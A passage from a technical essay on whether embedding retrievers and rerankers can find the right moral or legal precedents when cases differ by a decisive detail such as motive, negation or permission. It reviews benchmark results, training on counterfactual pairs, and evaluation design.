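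ColBERT could in principle match a negation word in the query with one in the paragraph. But in the examples that Weller and colleagues inspected, no word in the query had a negation word as its closest match, so the negation words in the paragraph added nothing to the score. ColBERT is more likely to match a word with more content, such as "suicide".

### Newer models on the same pairs

van den Elsen and colleagues reproduced most of these scores almost exactly in 2025 and added newer models. They also tested language models that read both paragraphs in one prompt and put them in order.

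| Type of model | Best score in 2023 | Best newer model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 11.1% | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
| Late interaction | 19.7% | none tested |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% (a Jina reranker) |
| Language model that orders both paragraphs | none tested | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

GritLM was the only bi-encoder to score above chance. The next best, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored 22.6%. Another bi-encoder built on the same seven-billion-parameter language model as GritLM scored 19.7%, so size doesn't explain GritLM's lead. GritLM's training also included generating text, which may have helped, but van den Elsen and colleagues didn't test this. Larger cross-encoders didn't always score higher either, since the Jina reranker beat some that were many times its size.

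Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 70.1% to 76.9% but lowered Mistral 7B's from 46.3% to 39.0%. The remaining errors of GPT-4o and o3-mini tended to be on harder pairs. One such pair required knowing that a "formal" exhibition is one that somebody officially organised. Today's best language models are far stronger than o3-mini and would probably make fewer such errors.

Based on the 2023 experiments, van den Elsen and colleagues remark that paired accuracy doesn't seem to correlate with ordinary ranking scores. They didn't calculate a correlation, but one of their own results supports the remark. They trained a bi-encoder on NevIR and compared two versions saved at different points. The versions passed 50.1% and 48.9% of the pairs, but their mean reciprocal ranks on MS MARCO, a collection of ordinary search queries, were 0.06 and 0.20 respectively. A designer who looked only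 at paired accuracy would have picked the version that was much worse at ordinary search.

Near-copies also make retrieval worse in a full collection. *Coverage Under Contradiction* adds rewritten documents that contradict the originals to six existing collections, then checks how many of the relevant subtopics the first 20 results still cover. Coverage fell by 5 to 27 percentage points, depending on the collection and the retriever. On a second measure that also accounts for the order of the results, the keyword formula BM25 held up better than both embedding models in all six collections. A case store full of edited versions could have the same problem.

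Some of the information about negation may be present in embeddings even when the ranking doesn't reflect it. *NSFL* (2026) replaces each document's score for the negated query q₂ with a combination of its scores for both queries:

S′(q₂, d) = 2S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

For the diary cases, this would add the interaction to S2's lead over S1 on Q2. On NevIR, it raised the share of pairs with both rankings correct by 19 to 25 percentage points. However, subtracting the first query's scores pushes the second ranking towards the reverse of the first, whatever the embeddings contain, and on NevIR the reverse is always correct. A system in use also receives Q2 without Q1, so it has nothing to subtract.

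### Changes that embeddings miss

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests small edits other than negation, using sets of three sentences. Each set has an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

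Two recent embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did much worse on image captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed. In one caption, people stand near a table with open pizza boxes, and in the distractor the boxes are closed. Another pair differs in whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building. In a third, a child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake, and in the distractor the child holds the cupcake and looks at the spoon.

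Many decisive details in moral cases are relations, such as who deceived whom, or attributes, such as whether a door was locked or open.

The good result on names may reflect word overlap. In the published example, "Justin Fleming was originally from" has a Jaccard index of 0.43 with its paraphrase, which repeats the name, and 0.25 with the distractor, so counting shared words would give the right answer. For the pizza boxes, it would give the wrong answer, because the index is 0.43 for the paraphrase and 0.80 for the distractor. A low score on the captions is therefore as ambiguous as one on Frias's naive test.

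The models did best when the main object of the caption changed, such as when clocks hung on the ceiling instead of the wall, even though those distractors also share nearly all their words with the original. So the kind of detail that changes seems to matter, as well as the wording.

Rizwan and colleagues also checked whether an earlier or later layer of a model would make a better embedding. Shared words misled all six models they tested at every layer, most strongly around the middle. The best layer was usually one of the last few, but not always the final one. Choosing a different layer might help a little but wouldn't remove the problem.

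### Precedents that courts cite

Court decisions supply the correct answers for a retrieval test, because judges name the earlier cases they rely on. In *SG-LegalCite*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 100,890 pairs from 8,523 judgments of Singapore's Supreme Court. Each pair consists of a cited case and the legal principle for which the court cited it. A retriever had to find the cited case among 999 others, using either a short summary of the facts or the same summary followed by the principle.

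Adding the principle greatly improved retrieval. SaulLM-7B, a language model trained on legal text, ranked the cited case first for 5.9% of queries with the facts alone and for 24.4% with the principle. Its mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.13 to 0.38. SBERT, a general-purpose bi-encoder, ranked the cited case first for 4.7% of queries without the principle and 12.9% with it. Adding a similar amount of text from around the citation instead raised SaulLM's first-place rate only to 9.6%, so the extra length doesn't explain the gain.

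The average judgment in the dataset has about 12 such pairs, all with the same facts, so a query that contains only the facts doesn't indicate which principle is at issue. This supports the idea that a precedent's relevance depends on the reason for using it, which a description of what happened may leave out.

This test is weaker evidence about cases like S3, the flatmate with permission. Lee and colleagues chose the 999 other cases at random, so few of them would have had similar facts but a different principle. A retriever could do well on the test and still prefer S3 to S1.

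The principle also came from the judgment itself, so somebody had already worked out which one applied. In a smaller test of 50 cases, a language model predicted the principle from the facts. SaulLM ranked the cited case first 5 times with the facts alone, 7 times with the predicted principle and 18 times with the real one. The difference between 5 and 7 could easily be chance. If this holds for moral cases, naming the consideration that decides a new case may be harder than finding precedents for it.

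The extracted principles were of mixed quality. Three legal experts rated a sample of them 3.22 out of 5 on average, with only moderate agreement. Better extraction might increase the benefit of adding the principle.

*ReaKase-8B* (2025) includes an example of the comparison missing from the Singapore test. The query was a case about whether coercion amounted to imminent peril. A version of the retriever without the courts' reasoning returned a case that cited the same section of the law but concerned procedural fairness and flawed evidence. With the reasoning added, the retriever found a case that applied the same test for peril but had a different outcome from the query, so matching verdicts would have missed it. The developers selected this single example, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning helps.

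### Similar rulings that conflict

Contradictory legal rulings can also be close together in an embedding. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) built a collection of 6,294 legal claims in everyday language, each linked to the relevant US Supreme Court cases. To find rulings that later cases had overturned, they looked for contradictions between claims from different cases. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair of claims, sampled up to 1,000 pairs from each band of similarity, and had a language model judge them.

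Similarity was between 0.70 and 0.95 for 95% of the contradictions it found, and between 0.80 and 0.97 for 95% of the pairs that made the same point. A similarity of 0.90 therefore gives little indication of whether two claims agree or conflict. For a store of moral cases, this suggests that a high similarity score may mean that two cases raise the same question but doesn't guarantee that they answer it the same way.

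Putta and colleagues took samples of about the same size from each similarity band, although the lower bands contain far more pairs, so their results don't show that 95% of all contradictions are between similar claims. Of more than 25 million pairs, only 199,203 had a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95, and the language model found 1,946 contradictions among those. If just one in 10,000 of the other pairs were contradictory, that would add about 2,500 contradictions, and samples of 1,000 would probably miss them. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks some contradictions between dissimilar claims but expect the number to be small.

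They also tested how well retrievers could find the right case for a claim among 3,299 cases. Recall@1 was 11.6% for BM25, 25.6% for ColBERT and 29.5% for the best embedding model without further training. Training that model on the dataset's own claims raised its recall to as much as 53.6%. But these scores don't measure sensitivity to a decisive detail, because the same case is the right answer for both a true claim and its negation, supporting one and refuting the other. A retriever could ignore the word "not" without lowering its score on this test, but it would fail every pair on NevIR.

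*What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a different problem in a drafting tool for UK judges. As a judge writes, the tool searches about 4,000 judgments for sentences similar to the last 100 characters of the draft. The developers and a legal expert graded the suggestions by whether they offered a real legal analogy. Suggestions with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more often repeated the draft almost word for word, perhaps because many judgments quote the same famous passage. A judge who sees ten such results might think that ten courts reasoned alike, when there is only one source.

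A moral case store could mislead in the same way. If one seed case produced ten near-copies with the same judgment, retrieving three of them would look like finding three independent precedents. Recording which seed each case came from would let the system return at most one or two cases per seed, as long as it kept any with the opposite judgment.

The evaluation was small, with eight test texts and ten suggestions for each of four versions of the tool. The expert's favourite version had the second-highest average similarity, 0.654 against 0.669 for the highest. That is weak evidence that similarity and analogy diverge, because the expert's least favourite version also had the lowest similarity. The grades of individual suggestions are better evidence, but they measure how useful a passage is as an analogy, so they don't show whether the tool confuses similar facts that fall under different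 principles.

Embedding models can still be useful for finding precedents. *LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval* (Premasiri, Ranasinghe and Mitkov, 2025) compared three large embedding models with BM25 on four collections of court cases from India, Canada and China. The best embedding model had a higher mean average precision than BM25 on every collection. The gap was widest on one of the Indian collections (0.47 against 0.16) and small on the Chinese one (0.14 against 0.12). Of the three embedding models, the one that ranked highest on the general benchmark MTEB did worst on all four collections. MTEB rank could also be a poor guide to choosing a retriever for moral cases.

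### Applying the results to moral cases

The ranking of model types on NevIR will probably carry over to moral pairs, because a cross-encoder reads both cases together and a bi-encoder reads them separately. The percentages are much less likely to, because they depend on the kind of edit, and moral cases allow many kinds.

A pair about consent, in which Tom says yes or no, closely resembles those in NevIR. A bi-encoder may well rank the same case first for both queries. The diary cases should be easier, because changing the motive also changes the topic. Pairs that reverse who did what to whom are likely to be hard, judging by the captions. An average over all these kinds of pairs would depend mostly on how many of each the designer included, so a moral benchmark should report a separate score for each kind.

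The legal results don't transfer as easily to moral cases, partly because a legal precedent's authority depends on jurisdiction. Singapore's courts are bound only by domestic precedents, and they use a different test for negligence from the English courts. An English case with nearly identical facts may therefore be the wrong one for them to follow. Moral cases have no jurisdictions, but a similar question about whose precedents apply would arise if a store recorded the judgments of several communities.

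Courts can also settle their own disagreements, but not disagreements between raters. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) gives an example from the Czech Constitutional Court, where two panels disagreed about whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects who refuse to give a DNA sample. The full court settled the question in 2010. A search on this question should return the conflicting decisions as well as the later ones, so the answer key has to include cases that no longer represent the law.

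Moral cases are at least shorter than legal judgments. In three of the four collections that Premasiri and colleagues used, the judgments average roughly 5,000 to 8,000 words, and much of that text is presumably unrelated to the point a later court cites them for. A diary case is only a sentence or two long, so the decisive detail is a larger part of the text and should have more influence on the embedding.

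A little evidence comes from retrieval by moral content. *MoralCLIP* (2025) retrains CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions, to recognise moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care and fairness. Given a description of a handshake, the original CLIP returned literal matches and sports scenes, while the retrained model returned morally similar descriptions from various settings. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a retriever can learn to match moral content across different settings. However, a moral foundation is much broader than a reason for a verdict. Care is at stake both when a nurse reads a patient's diary to prevent a suicide and when she reads it out of curiosity, betraying the patient's trust.

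## Training on pairs and other repairs

Most retrievers learn from questions and passages that they can match by subject, so nothing in their training separates two cases that differ only in motive. Paired cases could supply the missing examples through counterfactual augmentation, which adds minimally edited examples with changed labels to the training data. Researchers have tried this mostly on classifiers. Other repairs leave the embedding model unchanged and alter either its input text or how its results are processed.

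### Learning from edited film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of about 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One of them turned a sports film's "worst ever" scene into its "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers then trained several classifiers on the original reviews, the revised ones, or both. These are the accuracies for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, a small network trained from scratch:

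| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original tests | Bi-LSTM, revised tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, revised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

With the data held at 3,400 reviews, the mixture made BERT 9 points more accurate on revised reviews and about 2 points less accurate on original ones. It also raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar material, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

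The gain probably comes from breaking accidental associations. Simple classifiers had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers reversed the verdicts but kept the genres, so these words no longer predicted the verdict in the mix of original and revised reviews. Pairs could likewise break the association between nurses and good conduct in a case store where nurses nearly always act well.

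Later results were less encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits for SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence entails another. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained one model on 1,700 original examples and 6,600 edits of them, and another on 8,300 ordinary examples. The two models did about equally well on MNLI, a more varied dataset. The edited set had about 70% as many distinct short phrases, because each edit repeats most of its original. On test items with an irrelevant negation added, the model trained with the edits did worse than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

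Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the method's failures to the features that editors leave unchanged. If editors keep replacing "eating" with "drinking", a model learns to rely on the verb and may stop using the number of children in the sentence. In one test, a model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0% and the other 69.3%. In their simplified linear model, editing only some of the relevant features is worse than no augmentation if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

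A retriever trained only on pairs about motive could therefore get worse at recognizing differences in consent, which never differs within those pairs. Joshi and He found that mixing more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even when the amount of data stayed the same. This is a good reason to set quotas for kinds of decisive detail in training too. They also found that edited examples worked better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, and that a stronger pretrained model did better without them. Current embedding models have been trained on far more varied text, so they may gain less than BERT did.

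Training edits don't have to be minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied language. Training on these improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings worked better than training on edits made by people. This is a reason to include far analogies as well as minimal pairs in training data for moral cases.

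### The contrastive loss, one update at a time

A retriever assigns no labels, so its training examples must specify which case should be closer to a query. Each example consists of a query, a positive that should score high, and one or more negatives that should score low. For Q1, the flatmate who fears a suicide, the positive can be S4, the far analogy in which a hut warden opens a letter to locate a climber lost in a storm. The hard negative can be Q1's minimal-pair partner, the dinner case, in which the flatmate fears only that her friend will cancel dinner.

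The contrastive loss for a query q with positive p and negatives n is

L = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) / (e^(s(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q,n)/τ)) ]

Here s is the similarity score, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring negatives. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1.

A toy retriever with four features can illustrate an update. The features are private words, a shared flat, a mountain hut and the motive, and each has a weight that training can change. Q1 is (2, 2, 0, 1), S4 is (2, 0, 2, 1) and the dinner case is (2, 2, 0, −1). To score a case against Q1, the retriever multiplies their lists number by number, multiplies each product by the feature's weight, and adds up the results. With every weight at 1, S4 scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5 and the dinner case scores 4 + 4 + 0 − 1 = 7. If τ is 1, S4's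 share is 12%, the dinner case's share is 88%, and the loss is 2.13.

Each weight then changes by the learning rate (here 0.1) times the dinner case's share times the difference between the two cases' products for that feature. For the flat, the difference is 0 − 4 = −4, so its weight falls by 0.35. For the motive, the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2, so its weight rises by 0.18.

| | Weight of the flat | Weight of the motive | Score of S4 | Score of the dinner case |
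|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| After one update | 0.65 | 1.18 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| After two updates | 0.42 | 1.29 | 5.29 | 4.41 |

After two updates, the retriever ranks the precedents in the right order, but four fifths of the change comes from giving less weight to the flat. After about a dozen updates on this example alone, that weight falls below zero, and the retriever starts to prefer precedents that take place somewhere else. It has learned to choose the case that looks different, because that case is always the right one, and this is the same shortcut that makes Frias's naive comparison misleading.

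A second training example prevents this. Its positive is the email case, which has the same danger as Q1 and nearly the same words, and its negative is S5, in which the warden opens the letter to pass an idle hour. This example raises the weights of both the flat and the motive. The two examples' effects on the weight of the flat cancel out when that weight is zero, while both examples keep raising the weight of the motive. The four cases that test Q1 fairly are therefore also a fair training set.

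Neither example affects the weight for private words, because all the cases involve them. Training also needs ordinary negatives, such as a case about a stolen bicycle. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about classifiers. They added a contrastive loss to the usual classification loss and included each text's edited partner among the negatives. The partner draws the model toward the edited words, while unrelated negatives make it use the rest of the text. The edit has less influence in larger batches of training texts. Their method beat earlier ones on three of four unfamiliar datasets in each of two tasks, though some of the gains were slight.

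Hard negatives can also harm training. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), a technical report on small retrieval models, warns that training only on near-misses may not produce good general representations, and that many of the highest-scoring "negatives" are probably relevant documents that nobody labelled. Developers can filter out suspiciously similar negatives, but such a filter might also remove the dinner case, so it should skip pairs whose verdicts raters have checked. Training also often uses the other cases in a batch as negatives, and if S1 is one of them, the model learns to push a good precedent away from Q1.

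### What training on NevIR's pairs did

Nobody seems to have trained a retriever this way on moral precedents. In the closest experiment, Weller and colleagues trained three retrievers on the 948 training pairs in NevIR, the benchmark of paragraphs that differ by a negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues later repeated and extended the experiment.

Paired accuracy rose from 11.1% to 50.1% for a bi-encoder and from 34.9% to 71.3% for MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder. ColBERT also reached about 50%, but it took nearly 20 passes through the data to learn what the bi-encoder learned in fewer than three. Training moved the bi-encoder's embeddings of the two paragraphs in a pair further apart. This suggests that a bi-encoder fails on such pairs partly because of its training data, and not only because of the limits of a single embedding.

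However, ordinary search got worse. When van den Elsen and colleagues kept the version of MonoT5 that did best on NevIR's validation pairs, its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 0.16. The version with the best average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores reached 0.30, with equally high paired accuracy (71.6%). The same selection rule recovered some of the bi-encoder's losses. In one example they inspected, the trained bi-encoder no longer matched the name in the query and favoured documents about other famous people. A moral retriever could similarly learn to separate motives while returning cases about the wrong subject, so its developers should monitor ordinary retrieval throughout training.

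The improvement also transferred poorly to another kind of negation. The benchmark ExcluIR has queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Training on either NevIR or ExcluIR improved the cross-encoder's results on the other benchmark, but not those of the bi-encoder, ColBERT or the language model Mistral 7B. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute the cross-encoder's success to its size and to reading the query and document together. But Mistral 7B is about thirty times larger and also reads them together, so the reason remains unclear.

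Training on both datasets at once gave the best or nearly the best results on each. If moral pairs behave similarly, a bi-encoder will need training pairs for every kind of decisive detail it has to recognise.

### Moral foundations as training labels

Researchers have trained some embedding models on moral labels. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) used about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled with moral foundations. There were eleven labels: a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations, such as care and harm, and one for tweets without moral content. For each tweet, the positive example was another tweet with the same labels. The negative example had the opposite labels in half of the training data and labels from other foundations in the other half.

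To test the result, Park and colleagues embedded the words of a moral dictionary, divided them into ten clusters, and measured the share of words whose label was the most common one in their cluster. The share was 71% after training on tweets with labels and 56% for the same type of model without further training. It was 45% after training on the tweets without their labels, so exposure to moral text alone didn't teach the model to group it by foundation.

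Even the labelled training picked up some subject matter. Tweets about care and purity ended up fairly close together, partly because "god" was common in both, especially in tweets about Hurricane Sandy. Tweets about betrayal and subversion shared the words "Obama" and "protest".

A foundation is much broader than a reason, so training on foundations would pull S1, the frightened nurse, toward a case in which a mother reads her adult son's letters because she worries that he isn't eating properly. Most people would probably think the mother was wrong. Labels that combined the foundation with the verdict would separate the two cases, but would still group cases that are permissible for different reasons. With only ten labels, a store of 100,000 cases spread evenly among them would also leave 10,000 candidates for each query, even if the retriever identified every label correctly.

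One version of *MoralCLIP*'s training swaps images and descriptions between examples with matching moral labels, assuming this preserves their moral content. That makes sense for learning moral foundations, but in a case store it could attach the nurse's justification to the mother's story. Test designers already need written reasons for far analogies, and these would be better training labels for moral precedents.

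### Summarising a case before matching it

A system can also keep its embedding model and change the text that the model reads. A language model could summarise every stored case and every query under the same headings, leaving out the flat, the hospital and the hut. All the cases below involve someone looking at another person's private words, so two further headings are enough to separate them:

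| Case | Permission | Purpose | Matches with Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (flatmate, fears suicide) | none | prevent a death | – |
| S4 (warden, storm) | none | prevent a death | 2 |
| Dinner case | none | save a dinner plan | 1 |
| S5 (warden, idle hour) | none | pass the time | 1 |
| S3 (flatmate, permission) | given | not stated | 0 |

The far analogy now comes first and the case from the same flat comes last. But this works only because someone chose the right headings, since S4 and S5 would look identical without the purpose.

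Khojasteh and colleagues tested a form of this on stories. Before their program compares the events of two stories, a language model describes each event more abstractly. "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload" and gets the label "struggle" because it is a bad situation for the main character.

On the far analogies in ARN, the benchmark of stories that share a proverb, abstraction raised accuracy from 24% to 47% with the language model Qwen3-8B and from 20% to 46% with Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score 50%. Sourati and colleagues had chosen these analogies for their low similarity to the query, which put the program at a disadvantage. Abstraction seems to have removed most of that disadvantage, but these scores don't show that the program could recognise a far analogy. There is better evidence that the abstract descriptions contain useful information from 360 four-choice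 questions in another benchmark, where abstraction raised accuracy with Qwen3-8B from 17% to 46% and guessing would score 25%.

Qwen3-8B scored 52% on ARN's far analogies when asked to choose the analogous story directly, slightly better than the program's 47%. The program can prepare its descriptions in advance, though, which is an advantage with a large store. A stronger language model would probably write better descriptions, but moral summaries have an additional difficulty, because writing one requires already knowing which facts matter. In Lee and colleagues' legal experiment, a language model's guess at the relevant principle made little difference.

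Repairs to the similarity score look less promising, because *NSFL* needs the scores for both queries in a pair and Frias's correction for shared wording failed on a second set of texts.

### Retrieving broadly, then selecting

Another approach is to accept an imprecise first search and have a stronger model or a person decide which results apply. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) used an embedding search to retrieve 15 past cases. A person or a language model then marked each case as an applicable precedent or not, and the decisions in the selected cases determined the new decision. The language model assessed each case separately.

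They tested the method on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a comment would be kept or removed in each of three Reddit communities. The second was to predict how toxic two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse would rate a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the method with decisions based on written rules or guidelines.

Precedents made decisions significantly more accurate in four of the five groups. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the selection and 21 to 33 points when a language model did. The study had only 95 participants, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

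Letting the selected precedents determine the decision seems to have been important. Participants also gave their own decisions after reviewing the same cases, and in those four groups these were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The results were different for AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Participants' own decisions there were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules, while binding precedents gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community's tolerance of ambiguous comments may explain the difference. Even in this forum, participants were moderating comments, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles moral verdicts.

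Selection could correct both errors in the diary example. Given Q1, a good selector would accept S1 and reject S2 and S3. Paired cases can test selection separately, because they show whether the selector accepts S1 and rejects S2 for Q1, and does the opposite for Q2. A selector that flipped a coin would get all four decisions right only 6% of the time, and one that accepted every case about private messages would never get all four right.

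But a selector cannot recover a case that the search never retrieved. Suppose the first search finds a right precedent for 60% of queries, and the selector picks it 90% of the time. The system uses a right precedent for 54% of queries, and even a perfect selector would raise that only to 60%. If one case in a thousand in a store of 100,000 is more similar to Q1 than S4 is, S4 ranks about 101st, far outside a window of 15.

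Chen and Zhang calculated a similar upper limit, the accuracy of a selector that always picks the best available case. With small windows, this selector often fell short of perfect accuracy because, for some queries, no retrieved case had the right decision. The limit is generous for moral purposes, since it requires only a matching decision. S3 would meet that requirement for Q1, even though S3's verdict depends on permission.

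Retrieving more cases raises the limit but gives the selector more work and more chances to make a mistake. In Chen and Zhang's experiments, accuracy was erratic when the search returned one to three cases. It levelled off at about three cases in one group but was still improving at ten in another. A case store could search twice, once with the full text and once with a summary, and pass both lists to the selector. The second search might find S4 even if the first returned only stories about flatmates.

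### Keeping training pairs out of the test

A retriever trained on the diary pair may pass it by remembering those cases, so passing wouldn't show whether it can recognise motives elsewhere. Changing the names or the furniture doesn't make the pair a new test. The whole family of cases, including S1, S2, their queries and their far analogies, has to go into either the training set or the test set.

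New stories by the same authors aren't enough either, because editing leaves traces. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring both queries would catch a retriever that always favours original texts, but not one that matches edited queries with edited cases. If the author wrote S1 and Q1 first and then edited them to make S2 and Q2, such a retriever would pass the pair without using the motive. The author can prevent this by writing the frightened version of the stored cases first, but the curious version first for half of the queries.

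Authors have other habits that a model can learn, such as always putting the decisive detail at the end. Just 28 people wrote all the queries in NevIR, about 91 pairs each. Van den Elsen and colleagues warn that some of the gain from training on NevIR may come from a shortcut, such as fitting the distribution of the data. Their test on ExcluIR was therefore more informative than a test on more NevIR pairs would have been. A language model that writes moral cases for training can have such habits too, so a different model or a person should write the test.

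The training and test pairs should cover different topics, because a retriever might learn which details matter in stories about privacy without learning anything about promises or medical care. Some kinds of decisive detail should also appear only in the test, since Joshi and He's models did well on the kinds of edit they were trained on but sometimes did worse than the baseline on others. Reporting these results separately would show how far the training carries over. Choosing when to stop training requires a third set of pairs, because a designer who picks the version with the best test score has used the test to improve the model.

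This separation makes training labor-intensive. If each moral pair has two queries and two stored cases, and 100 raters judge each of these four items, a training set as large as NevIR's would take about 379,000 judgments. Training can work with fewer raters and some wrong labels, but a project that can produce only a few hundred well-checked pairs should probably keep them all for testing. On NevIR, o3-mini without training on the pairs did better than MonoT5-base with it, so using a strong language model as the selector may be a better first repair.
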